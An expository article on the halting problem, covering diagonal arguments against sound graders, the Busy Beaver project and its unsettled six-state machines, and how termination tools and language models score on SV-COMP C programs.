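A theorem by Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, concerns an agent, human or artificial, that studies software for answering halting questions. The theorem does not require the grader to be sound. Suppose the agent can prove, for each question, whether the software gives a wrong answer, and can also prove what the answer is. Then the agent can prove the answer to some halting question and also prove that the software does not answer it correctly.

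The question is about a diagonal program that does the opposite of the software's answer and waits forever if there is no answer. If the agent proves that the software is wrong about this program, the opposite answer is right. If the agent proves that the software does not give a wrong answer, the software cannot have given any answer, so the program waits forever. The software may be wrong about infinitely many other programs. The agent's advantage comes from knowing where the software goes wrong.

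### Strengthening the grader again and again

Panigrahy and Sharan point out that building a new grader A′ that also certifies G only moves the problem to a new case. Adding a list of exceptions to a halting grader fails for the same reason.

Turing studied a similar process for theories in his doctoral work, as Aaronson explains in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*. One starts with a theory F and adds the axiom that F is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. At each stage, a machine can search the current theory for a contradiction and halt if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, this machine runs forever, which the next theory can prove but the current one cannot. One can also combine all the finite stages into a single theory, called stage ω, and continue with stage ω + 1. Ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, label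 the stages.

Turing asked whether, for every machine M that runs forever, some stage proves that it does. One does, already at stage ω + 1, but only because of how its axioms are listed. A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a program to list them, and the theory's power depends on which program one chooses. Turing's program lists the usual consistency axioms for as long as M has not halted. If M halts, the program lists an axiom stating that the theory it is listing is consistent, which makes the theory inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The next stage assumes that this theory is consistent, and so it proves that M never halts. But this assumption is true only if M runs forever, so one has to know that already to have a good reason for accepting the assumption.

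Solomon Feferman later showed that some ways of continuing through the ordinals prove every true claim of the form "M never halts". Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that other ways do not, and that any successful way must be more complicated than the system of notations for the ordinals, so no program could follow it. If a program repeatedly strengthens a grader according to a fixed rule, the process is itself a single grader with its own diagonal program.

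### Every instance

The definition of human-level reasoning requires a system to match people on every instance, so a grader that settled every halting question anyone had ever asked but abstained on G would not qualify. No individual person would meet a similar standard either. If Alice says only true things, she cannot say "Alice will never say this sentence", but Bob, who trusts her, can see that it is true.

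Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. The theorem does not show how often a grader has to abstain on ordinary code. They also speculate that programs that call an AI system to reason about themselves may become plausible as such systems become more general. Such a program would cause trouble only if it also acted against the system's verdict.

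Blind spots can also arise without diagonal programs. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant instance once the instances' shortest descriptions exceed some length.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his central claim, that a consistent system with simple arithmetic contains unprovable formulas "which we can see to be true". It also quotes a later version by the physicist Roger Penrose, who supposes that he is the formal system F. Then F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F". Penrose can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it, and he concludes that he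 is not F.

The usual objection, which goes back to Turing, is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. In a 1947 lecture, which Charlesworth quotes, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In 1951, Gödel concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that if human mathematical reasoning is consistent, then either no program can simulate it or human reasoning can never establish some truths of arithmetic.

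*Provability of Consistency* (2026) criticises the argument on different grounds. It holds that the formula Gödel used for consistency expresses a stronger condition than consistency, and that PA can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to Hilbert's. Even if this is right, it does not help A with G, because Panigrahy and Sharan's proof applies to any program A, whatever A can verify about its own derivations.

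Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the argument of Lucas and Penrose, who claim that humans can outdo every machine. The theorem applies only to systems that are sound and that somebody assumes to be sound. It does not rule out that an AI system could match people on every instance if the system is sometimes wrong, or if it is sound but nobody has grounds to assume so. It also does not imply that minds are not machines, because a machine can use the assumption of soundness as well as a person can.

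Arguments about what humans can prove also risk paradox. Charlesworth gives the example "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true." If the sentence were false, some human could correctly prove it, and it would be true. So it seems it must be true. But a human has just given this argument, and if the argument is a correct proof, the sentence is false. Charlesworth avoids the paradox by replacing the vague idea of a correct proof with proofs in a fixed formal system. In Panigrahy and Sharan's construction, the self-reference involves only A, a definite program, and not what humans can prove.

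## Deciding which small Turing machines halt: the Busy Beaver project

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem does not show how common programs that force a sound grader to abstain are, or whether they occur at all unless someone builds them deliberately. The Busy Beaver contest is a way to find out, because it requires deciding whether each Turing machine of a given size halts.

### The contest

Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver contest in 1962. It covers all Turing machines that have n states and use only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that halts.

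Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine that is still running after that will never halt. Therefore, no program can compute S(n) for every n. But there are finitely many n-state machines for any one n, so the halting theorem does not rule out finding S(5).

Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* why the blank tape matters. A tiny machine can simulate any other machine if its tape contains a description of that machine, but then nearly all the complexity is in the description. When the tape starts blank, the complexity has to come from the machine's own rules.

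Radó thought in 1963 that finding S(4) was hopeless with the methods of the time. Allen Brady found in 1983 that it is only 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and Brady predicted a year later that nobody would ever prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer. The bbchallenge collaboration, an online group started in 2022 whose members mostly have no academic post, announced a proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* describes the proof.

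### Listing the machines

A five-state machine has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule can take 20 forms or be missing, and a machine halts when it reaches a missing rule. This gives 21<sup>10</sup> machines, or about 16.7 trillion, but many of them differ only in rules they never use or in the names of their states.

The collaboration avoids most of these duplicates by filling in a rule only when a machine reaches it. It starts with a machine that has no rules. Whenever a machine halts because a rule is missing, the collaboration adds a new machine to the list for each way of filling in that rule. If a machine runs forever, it never uses its missing rules, so they can stay blank. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

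Each machine then goes through a series of "deciders". These are sound, incomplete graders that always finish and return "halts", "runs forever" or "unknown".

| Method | Machines that run forever | Machines that halt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting repetition | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Closed sets built from short windows | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Closed sets built from repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata supplied in advance | 40 | 0 |
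| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

The first two methods settle 99.996% of the list.

### Detecting repetition

The first decider runs a machine for a fixed number of steps. At each step, it records the machine's state, the head position and the symbol under the head. It then looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row at the end of the record.

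Such a repetition proves nothing by itself, because the machine may meet a different symbol the next time. But it does prove that the machine runs forever in two cases:

- **The head starts both passes on the same cell.** On the second pass, the machine reads the same symbols as on the first, so it writes the same symbols in the same cells. The state, the tape and the head position after the second pass are the same as after the first, so the machine repeats this pass forever.
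- **The head starts both passes on the rightmost cell it has reached so far.** All the cells further right still contain 0. On the third pass, the machine finds either these untouched 0s or symbols that the second pass left, which match those that the first pass left in the corresponding cells. The third pass therefore copies the second, further to the right, and so do all later passes. The same argument works on the left.

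With a limit of 130 steps, this decider settles 97% of the machines on the list. It misses loops that begin too late. One five-state machine, Skelet #1, starts to repeat only after about 5.4 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps.

### Finding a closed set

Many machines run forever without ever settling into a loop. Here is a small example with three states, which starts in state A:

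| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | halt | write 1, move left, go to A |

This machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and adds a 1 at each end. Every sweep is longer than the last, so the first decider returns "unknown".

A configuration consists of a machine's state, the contents of its tape, and the position of its head. To prove that a machine never halts, it is enough to find a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and is closed, meaning that one step from any configuration in the set leads to a configuration in the set. The machine starts in the set and never leaves it, so it never halts. The set may also contain configurations that the machine never reaches,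 which makes such sets much easier to find.

The second decider builds its set from windows, which show only the cell under the head and the n cells on either side. With n = 1, it handles the example as follows:

1. It starts with the window 0 [A0] 0, meaning that the machine is in state A and reads a 0 between two other 0s.
2. It applies the machine's rule, which is to write 1, move right and go to B. The new window is 1 [B0] ?, where the question mark stands for a cell that has just come into view.
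3. It replaces the question mark with every symbol that might be there. At first this is only 0. Whenever the head moves left, the cell on the right of the window drops out of view, and the decider adds its symbol to the symbols that may reappear on that side. It keeps a similar list for the left.
4. It treats each new window in the same way, and goes back to earlier windows when the lists grow. If a window leads to a halt, the decider returns "unknown". If no new windows appear, it returns "runs forever".

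For the example, the process ends with eleven windows:

- 0 [A0] 0, 0 [A0] 1, 1 [A0] 1, 0 [A1] 1 and 1 [A1] 1;
- 1 [B0] 0, 1 [B0] 1, 1 [B1] 0 and 1 [B1] 1;
- 0 [C1] 1 and 1 [C1] 1.

The machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state C, and no window on the list contains this combination. When the machine is in state B, the cell to the left of its head always holds a 1, so it reads a 1 when it moves left into state C.

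One of these windows, 1 [A0] 1, never occurs in the real run, because the block of 1s has no gaps. It does no harm here, but for another machine such a window might lead to a halt, and the decider would abstain on a machine that runs forever. Wider windows reduce the problem, as does a version of the decider that also records which states have recently visited each cell.

The configurations that fit a list of windows form a regular set, which means a device with a fixed amount of memory, called a finite automaton, can recognise them by reading along the tape. Regular sets and the loop detector are enough for every four-state machine, but the collaboration strongly suspects that they are not enough for five states. An intensive search found no regular set that works for 17 of the five-state machines, and the proof handles these with automata that also keep a running total.

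### The last thirteen machines

The deciders could not settle thirteen machines. Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had picked out all thirteen in 2003 with his own program, though he considered five easy to settle by hand. One of the other eight, Skelet #10, runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and it would halt if the counters ever got out of sync. Skelet #17, the last to be settled, transforms a list of numbers in a complicated way and would halt if the first two numbers were 0 and all the rest even. The proof that this never happens takes almost 7,000 lines.

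An anonymous contributor called mxdys assembled the whole argument in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks formal proofs. The proof establishes that each decider is sound, then generates the 181,385,789 machines and runs the deciders on them inside Coq. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file, which states the theorem and defines its terms. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude to translate the proof into Lean, except for the proofs for two machines, which were translated within days, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026).

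No five-state machine turned out to depend on an open mathematical problem, which the collaboration calls surprising and lucky.

### Six states

The same way of listing machines gives about 33 billion with six states. Even machines that halt can be hard to settle at this size, because some run too long for anyone to run them to the end. The current record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps to halt. That number is a tower of powers of 2 whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The proof that the machine halts uses general rules that each summarise a huge number of steps.

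In May 2023 the community's list of unsettled six-state machines had 1,458,704 entries. A year later, after the five-state deciders had been applied, BusyBeaverWiki listed 35,788. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 were left on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. The 1,303 amount to about one machine in 25 million.

AI systems have settled some of these machines. The number of unsettled machines fell from 964 to 797 in September 2026, and that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* credits much of the progress to the growing use of AI solvers. GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, helped settle 22 machines with two states and five symbols. BusyBeaverWiki notes that mxdys confirmed these proofs in Rocq on 3 November 2026, leaving 37 machines of that size unsettled.

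*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models. It runs a Turing machine, compresses the tape into repeated blocks, guesses arithmetic rules for the block lengths, and proves the rules in Lean. The system found exact rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. Each of these machines halts if and only if its rules ever lead to a certain kind of configuration, and whether they do is still open.

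### Antihydra

The community calls a machine a Cryptid if the question of whether it halts amounts to a mathematical problem that looks very hard. The best-known six-state example is Antihydra, which the community identified in June 2024. Its behaviour follows a simple calculation. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0, and repeat two rules:

- if the number x is even, add 2 to the counter and replace x with 3x/2;
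- if x is odd, subtract 1 from the counter and replace x with (3x − 1)/2.

Antihydra halts if and only if the counter ever has to go below 0.

| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

If each number is equally likely to be even or odd, independently of the others, the counter rises by half a point per step on average. The chance that it ever falls one point below its present value is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. For it to fall by a billion points, this has to happen a billion times in succession. Computations have already taken the counter past a billion, and the collaboration puts the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than one in 10<sup>200,000,000</sup>.

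This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the numbers are not random. The collaboration knows of machines that provably run forever even though a poor probabilistic model predicts that they will certainly halt. A proof that Antihydra runs forever would have to rule out a long run of mostly odd numbers, and mathematicians have no general method for this. The Collatz conjecture, about a similar rule that halves even numbers and replaces odd numbers x with 3x + 1, has remained unproved for decades.

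John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can answer all questions about a general family of such rules. Dos Santos and colleagues point out that this does not show that any particular Cryptid's halting question is impossible to settle from the axioms of set theory. A new idea may be enough to settle whether Antihydra halts.

Other six-state machines lead to equally short questions. One halts if and only if two numbers, a and b, ever become equal. They start at a = 1 and b = 2. At each step, if a is at least b, the pair (a, b) becomes (a − b, 4b + 2). Otherwise, it becomes (2a + 1, b − a). Nobody knows whether a and b are ever equal.

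Antihydra is one of the machines on the list and was not built to defeat a grader. Unlike a diagonal program, it does not run a grader on itself, so a verdict about it would not change what it does.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Larger machines can encode problems that people choose. A machine with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so finding S(25) would require settling the conjecture. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia described a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge proved the hypothesis two months later, so we know that the machine runs forever.

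The usual axioms are not enough to prove whether some machines halt. One such machine halts if it finds a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, neither ZF nor ZFC can prove that this machine runs forever. ZF also cannot prove the value of S(n), where n is the machine's number of states. If it could, simulating the machine for S(n) steps and finding it still running would complete a proof in ZF that the machine runs forever.

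The smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and used Claude to formalise the result in Rocq. The record was 432 states until 11 October, and people working with ChatGPT made two of the four improvements since then. Yedidia and Aaronson started this line of work in 2016 with a 7,910-state machine that depends on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof.

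ZF therefore first fails at some number of states from 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectures that this number is at most 20. If he is right, sound graders that rely on the usual axioms will be unable to prove whether some machines halt, even when the machine's full description fits on a few lines.

### What share of programs a grader can settle

Sound graders leave only a tiny share of small machines unsettled. Whether the share stays tiny for larger programs depends on how the programs are encoded.

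In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov studied Turing machines whose tape has a left edge and continues forever to the right. A run ends if the head moves off the edge. They proved that a fast program can decide whether a machine halts for a set of machines whose share of all n-state machines tends to 100% as n grows.

If an n-state Turing machine has randomly chosen rules and starts at the left edge of its tape, every rule it uses is new until it repeats a state, so its head is equally likely to move left or right at each step. A machine with many states usually takes about √n steps before it repeats a state, and a random walk that long very probably falls off the edge. With a million states, about 97% of machines fall off before repeating a state. The grader only has to run each machine until it falls off or repeats a state, and abstain in the second case.

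This proof does not apply to the Busy Beaver machines, because their tape continues in both directions and has no edge for the head to fall off. A much weaker result does apply. If each rule's next state is chosen at random from the n states and a halting state, about 13.5% of large machines have no rule that leads to halting. A grader can certify that these machines never halt by reading their rules.

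Laurent Bienvenu, Damien Desfontaines and Alexander Shen studied the same question for optimal machines, which are a class of programming languages. A language is optimal if any program in another language can be replaced by one with the same output that is at most c bits longer, where c depends only on the other language. For an optimal language, every sound grader misses at least some fixed share of programs, however long the programs get.

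To see why, take a sound grader A that always finishes, and consider the programs of at most n bits. Run every program that A grades as halting, and list the outputs. Then take the first 2<sup>n−d</sup> strings that are not on this list, for some fixed number d. Each of these strings is determined by A, d and its position among them, and the position takes n − d bits to write. If d is large enough, the whole description fits into n bits, so some program of at most n bits prints the string.

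A must abstain on that program, because answering "halts" would have put the string on the list, and A would be wrong if it answered "runs forever". There are 2<sup>n−d</sup> such strings and fewer than 2<sup>n+1</sup> programs, so A abstains on at least a 2<sup>−d−1</sup> share of the programs, where d depends on the length of A but not on n.

The share of programs that A is guaranteed to miss can be extremely small. If A takes a thousand bits to write down, d is at least about a thousand, and the argument shows only that A misses about one program in 2<sup>1000</sup>. A grader could therefore settle 99.996% of programs in an optimal language without contradicting the theorem.

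The two results differ because a table of rules wastes so much space. Most of the machines that Hamkins and Miasnikov's grader settles stop after using a tiny part of their table, whatever the rest contains. An optimal language cannot have this much waste in almost all of its programs. Neither theorem predicts how well a grader will do on ordinary code, because people do not write programs at random in either notation.

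## Termination tools and language models on C programs

Programmers usually intend their loops to finish and can often say briefly why they will, such as that a counter falls on every pass. Termination tools are incomplete graders that search for such reasons automatically. The claims they grade are harder to settle than those in the Busy Beaver contest, where every machine starts on a blank tape, because a C program may read inputs and the claim is that it halts on all of them. Test runs alone usually cannot show that a program halts on every input or that it runs forever on one, so either verdict needs an argument.

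### Ranking functions

A ranking function assigns an integer to each state of a loop, where a state is the current values of the loop's variables. The integer must be at least 0 whenever the loop begins another pass, and every pass must lower it. It can fall only finitely many times before it drops below 0, so the loop ends. For a loop that subtracts 1 from x while x is positive, x itself is a ranking function.

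Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, discuss a less obvious case:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

Here x and y may start at any whole numbers, including negative ones, and the analysis ignores the limited size of integers in C. If y starts below 0, x grows at first. Many tools begin by searching for a linear ranking function, ax + by + c, but this loop has none. Each pass lowers ax + by + c by ay − b, which has to be positive for every y. If a is not 0, some values of y make it negative. If a is 0, b must be negative, so by + c is negative once y is large enough, even though x may still be positive.

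A ranking function in two phases does work. While y is 0 or less, −y falls by 1 on every pass. Once y is positive, x falls on every pass. For a start at x = 3 and y = −2, the values are:

| Passes completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| y | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every deterministic loop that always ends has a ranking function, which is the number of iterations remaining. When a tool fails on such a loop, it is because the tool could not find a ranking function that it can write down and check.

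### Recurrent sets

To prove that a program can run forever, a tool looks for a recurrent set. This is a set of states that some run reaches, in which the loop's condition always holds, and from which at least one possible next pass leads back into the set. For example, a loop that adds 2 to x while x is even never ends if x starts even, and the even numbers are a recurrent set. Recurrent sets resemble the closed sets of the Busy Beaver project, but a C program may read a new input on each pass, and only some sequence of inputs has to keep it in the set.

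### Intervals and "unknown"

Both methods often need facts about which values a variable can take. For example, repeatedly subtracting y from x is certain to bring x down to 0 only if y stays positive. Abstract interpretation gets such facts without running the program on every input. It replaces exact values with a coarser description that is certain to include them all. In the simplest version, the description is an interval for each variable.

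Consider a program that always stops:

```
x = input from 0 to 10
y = x
if x - y is not 0:  loop forever
stop
```

An interval analyser goes through it line by line:

1. After the first line, x is in [0, 10].
2. After the second, y is in [0, 10] too. The analyser does not record that y equals x.
3. The smallest possible difference between a number in [0, 10] and another in [0, 10] is −10 and the largest is 10, so x − y is in [−10, 10].
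4. This interval contains numbers other than 0, so the analyser can't rule out the endless loop, and it returns "unknown".

If the third line tested whether x + y is below 0, the analyser would find that x + y is in [0, 20] and prove that the program stops. Such proofs are sound because the intervals include every possible value. The intervals may also include impossible values, so an interval that contains a bad value does not prove that the value can occur.

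A finer description that also recorded equations between variables would settle the example, but it would take more computation and still fail on other programs. In *Program analysis is harder than verification* (2018), Patrick Cousot, Roberto Giacobazzi and Francesco Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for such analysers. No sound analyser always finds the strongest true description of what a program does, unless the descriptions it can choose from are trivial. Carpenter and Giacobazzi show in *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) that no program can list exactly the programs on which a non-trivial abstraction loses no precision.

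### Finding a claim and checking one

An analyser must produce a claim about a program, such as "the output is between 0 and 20". A verifier takes a program and a claim about it, and only has to return "true" or "don't know". Any analyser can be used as a verifier by running it and checking whether its claim implies the given one. Cousot and colleagues ask whether any verifier can also be used to build an analyser.

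A verifier can be turned into an equally strong analyser, under mild conditions, if there are only finitely many possible claims. The analyser runs the verifier on every claim and combines those that the verifier proves. No general method does this when there are infinitely many possible claims.

Let M be any program that takes no input, and let P be the program that runs M and then outputs the number of steps M took. The possible claims are "the output of P never exceeds n", for each number n, and "there may be no limit". A verifier can handle the claim for n by running M for n steps and returning "true" if M has halted by then and "don't know" otherwise. An analyser at least as strong would have to return some limit whenever M halts. If it returned a limit n, running M for n steps would show whether M ever halts. If it returned "there may be no limit", that would mean M runs forever. The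 analyser would therefore solve the halting problem, while the verifier is an ordinary program.

### How the competition scores a verdict

The main public test of these tools is SV-COMP, an annual competition in software verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes its rules. Each task consists of a program, a property such as termination, and the expected verdict. A tool has 15 minutes of processor time per task.

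| Verdict | If it is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "does not terminate" | +1 with a confirmed witness, otherwise 0 | −16 |
| "unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A witness for non-termination describes a path into an endless loop and around it, and a separate program called a validator checks the witness. Witnesses for termination do not yet affect the score, so a tool earns two points for answering "terminates" whenever that is the expected verdict, even if it has no proof.

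These numbers determine how confident a grader should be before it answers. If "terminates" is right with probability p, the expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 16/17, or about 94.1%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same if every right verdict comes with a confirmed witness. If only a fraction v of them do, the expected score is vp − 16(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 16/(16 + v), which is about 97.5% for v = 0.41.

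A grader that always abstains scores 0. In the 2025 competition, 65.6% of the termination tasks were programs that terminate, so a grader that always returned "terminates" would have lost almost 10 points per task on average. The scoring rule does not require soundness, but it penalizes errors so heavily that a grader needs either proofs or a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

### Language models as graders

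In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. The researchers outlined the scoring in the prompt and asked for a verdict, with a witness if the verdict was non-termination. The models had no tools and no special training for the task.

Each model answered every task 20 times. For the main result, the researchers drew ten of these answers at random. They accepted a verdict only if all the answers that gave a verdict agreed, and otherwise recorded the result as "unknown".

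| Model | Score with one answer | Score with a vote of ten | "Unknown" after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

Out of a possible 4,079 points, the three best tools in the competition were PROTON (3,685), UAutomizer (3,334) and AProVE (2,219). With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do considerably better.

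Much of this success comes from abstaining. With a single answer per task, Qwen3-32B scored barely more than a grader that always abstains. Voting raised its score by 2,670 points without any change to the model. Even GPT-5, limited to one answer per task, would have finished behind UAutomizer.

Voting removes errors that a model makes only some of the time. Suppose a program runs forever and a model wrongly answers "terminates" half the time. Ten independent answers will all be wrong only once in 1,024 votes. But if the model makes this mistake 99% of the time, all ten will be wrong in about 90% of votes. A unanimous vote is therefore not a proof, and a grader that relies on one is not sound.

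The exact ranking also deserves little weight. SV-COMP counts four subcategories equally, although the smallest had 34 tasks and the largest 1,822. A point in the smallest was worth about 17 points in the final score, and one wrong answer of "terminates" there lowered the final score by about 548. GPT-5 was only 165 points behind PROTON and 186 ahead of UAutomizer. Computing resources also differed, since the tools ran on ordinary processors with a time limit and the models did not.

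### Right verdicts without valid witnesses

When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program does not terminate, its witness passed the validator's check only 41.4% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 40.7%. Most of the rejected witnesses were well formed but did not describe an infinite run that the validator could confirm.

These figures probably understate how well the models would have done in the competition, because it accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only UAutomizer. The witness format is also awkward, because it requires a graph of program states with line numbers and labelled transitions. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid witness 80% of the time.

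For the same 40 programs, the researchers tried a simpler kind of evidence, a formula for the inputs on which the program runs forever. One of their programs repeats a step as long as y is positive. If x is negative, the step sets y to −x − 1, and otherwise it lowers y by 1. The program runs forever exactly when y is positive and x is below −1. For x = −5, for example, y becomes 4 and stays there.

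People worked out the correct formula for each program, and an automatic prover checked whether the model's formula was equivalent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's formula was equivalent 87% of the time, and 77% on another 40 programs whose conditions involve products and squares. So on short programs at least, the model usually identifies why a program fails to stop, which is hard to do by just guessing whether it stops.

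A user with a new program has no expected verdict to compare with, so an answer with a confirmed witness is much more useful than the same answer without one. The models supplied a confirmed witness for only about 40% of the programs that run forever.

### The 2026 competition

SV-COMP 2026 had 2,146 termination tasks, with a highest possible score of 3,734. The same three tools won, according to Beyer and Strejček:

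| Tool | Score | Solved | Right, but witness unconfirmed | Wrong | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 583 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | 1,011 | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |

Together, the three tools returned 4,559 verdicts, one of which was wrong. They left between 9% and 51% of the tasks without a usable verdict, a far larger share than the Busy Beaver deciders left among small Turing machines.

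PROTON leads the others partly because it can answer "terminates" without a proof. Sultan and colleagues report that the 2025 version first searches for recurrent states, which is a sound way to show non-termination. If it finds none, it falls back on checks that make termination very likely. Under the scoring rule, this gains points on average as long as the checks are right more than 94.1% of the time, and PROTON returned no wrong "terminates" answers in 2026.

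How well a tool does depends heavily on the kind of code, so the competition's overall ranking is of little use to someone who wants to check drivers. The competition ranks tools separately on termination tasks taken from larger software systems, and SV-COMP's results tables (2026) show large reversals there. On 215 tasks from Linux device drivers, most of which do not terminate, UAutomizer scored 201 of 257 points and PROTON only 37. On 32 tasks that use uthash, a C library for hash tables, PROTON scored 54 of 64 points and UAutomizer 0.

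### Models that propose and tools that check

Language models can also supply the idea for a proof and leave the verdict to a sound tool. Li and colleagues built a system of this kind, called RAINFALL. It marks four places in a program where the model has to add code that computes a ranking function and statements that the function falls and stays above its limit. Three checks follow:

1. **Is the program unchanged?** A model may replace x = x − y with x = x − 1 in the loop above. Then x is a valid ranking function, but for a different program.
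2. **Are the added statements complete?** A model may leave out the requirement that the second phase falls, and the remaining statements would then also hold for some loops that run forever.
3. **Are the statements true?** UAutomizer tries to prove them. If the model proposes x − 2 instead of x for the second phase, UAutomizer finds a counterexample at x = 1 and y = 1, where both parts of the ranking function are already negative but the loop still has a pass to run.

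If a check fails, RAINFALL sends the reason back to the model, which tries again. The model's errors make this process take longer, but no number of them can cause a wrong verdict.

The researchers tested RAINFALL on 358 C programs from earlier studies. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model than those in the voting study, it proved that 333 of them (93%) terminate. PROTON did so for 87%, and UAutomizer and AProVE for 79% each. RAINFALL and the conventional part of PROTON together proved termination for 346 programs. RAINFALL proved termination for more programs, and in less time, with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

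These results are not comparable with the competition scores. Every program in the test terminates and has a single loop, so the test doesn't measure how well RAINFALL handles programs with several loops. RAINFALL also has no method for proving non-termination and, like most work on ranking functions, leaves integer overflow to a separate check.

Models do not perform equally well on every task of this type. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared GPT-5 with conventional tools on writing programs that meet a formal specification. The tools matched or beat GPT-5 in all four areas tested and were faster. However, GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, without the feedback that RAINFALL gives.

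Language models have trailed conventional solvers on some decidable problems, such as planning. Sultan and colleagues suggest that undecidable problems may suit them better because these call for heuristics instead of exhaustive search. Undecidability can't be the whole explanation, because termination is undecidable over the infinite set of all programs but not over any 2,328 of them. They also suggest that the benchmarks differ, which seems more plausible. Many planning and logic benchmarks are artificially generated, while people contributed the SV-COMP programs over many years, and those programs look more like ordinary code.

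### Programs the benchmarks leave out

Every SV-COMP task has an expected verdict, so somebody must have worked out the answer, or at least believed they had. This excludes the programs that would be hardest for a grader. For example, the Antihydra machine can be written in a few lines of code, but it could not be a task because nobody knows whether it halts. A high score on the benchmark is therefore evidence of how well a tool handles programs whose behaviour people already understand.

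None of the tasks was written to defeat the grader either. A language model with a voting rule is a program, so it has a diagonal program too, but the benchmark does not include one. The scores also do not measure how the models would respond to less direct attempts to mislead them, such as false comments or confusing code. Sultan and colleagues leave tests with adversarial rewriting to future work.

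The tasks and their expected verdicts are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. Renaming functions and variables did not lower scores on a related benchmark, and the formulas for non-terminating inputs were in a new format that the models could not have copied. The researchers also cite the drop in scores on longer programs, but this is weaker evidence because longer programs are harder both to memorise and to analyse.

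The programs averaged about 6,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Those for which GPT-5 correctly returned "terminates" averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those for which it wrongly returned "terminates" averaged about 13,500. GPT-5 also failed on about 15% of the programs that run several threads at once, but on almost none of those that test simple loops, arrays or recursion. Most large software is far longer than any of these programs, and much of it runs many threads.

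## Graders that only check a supplied proof

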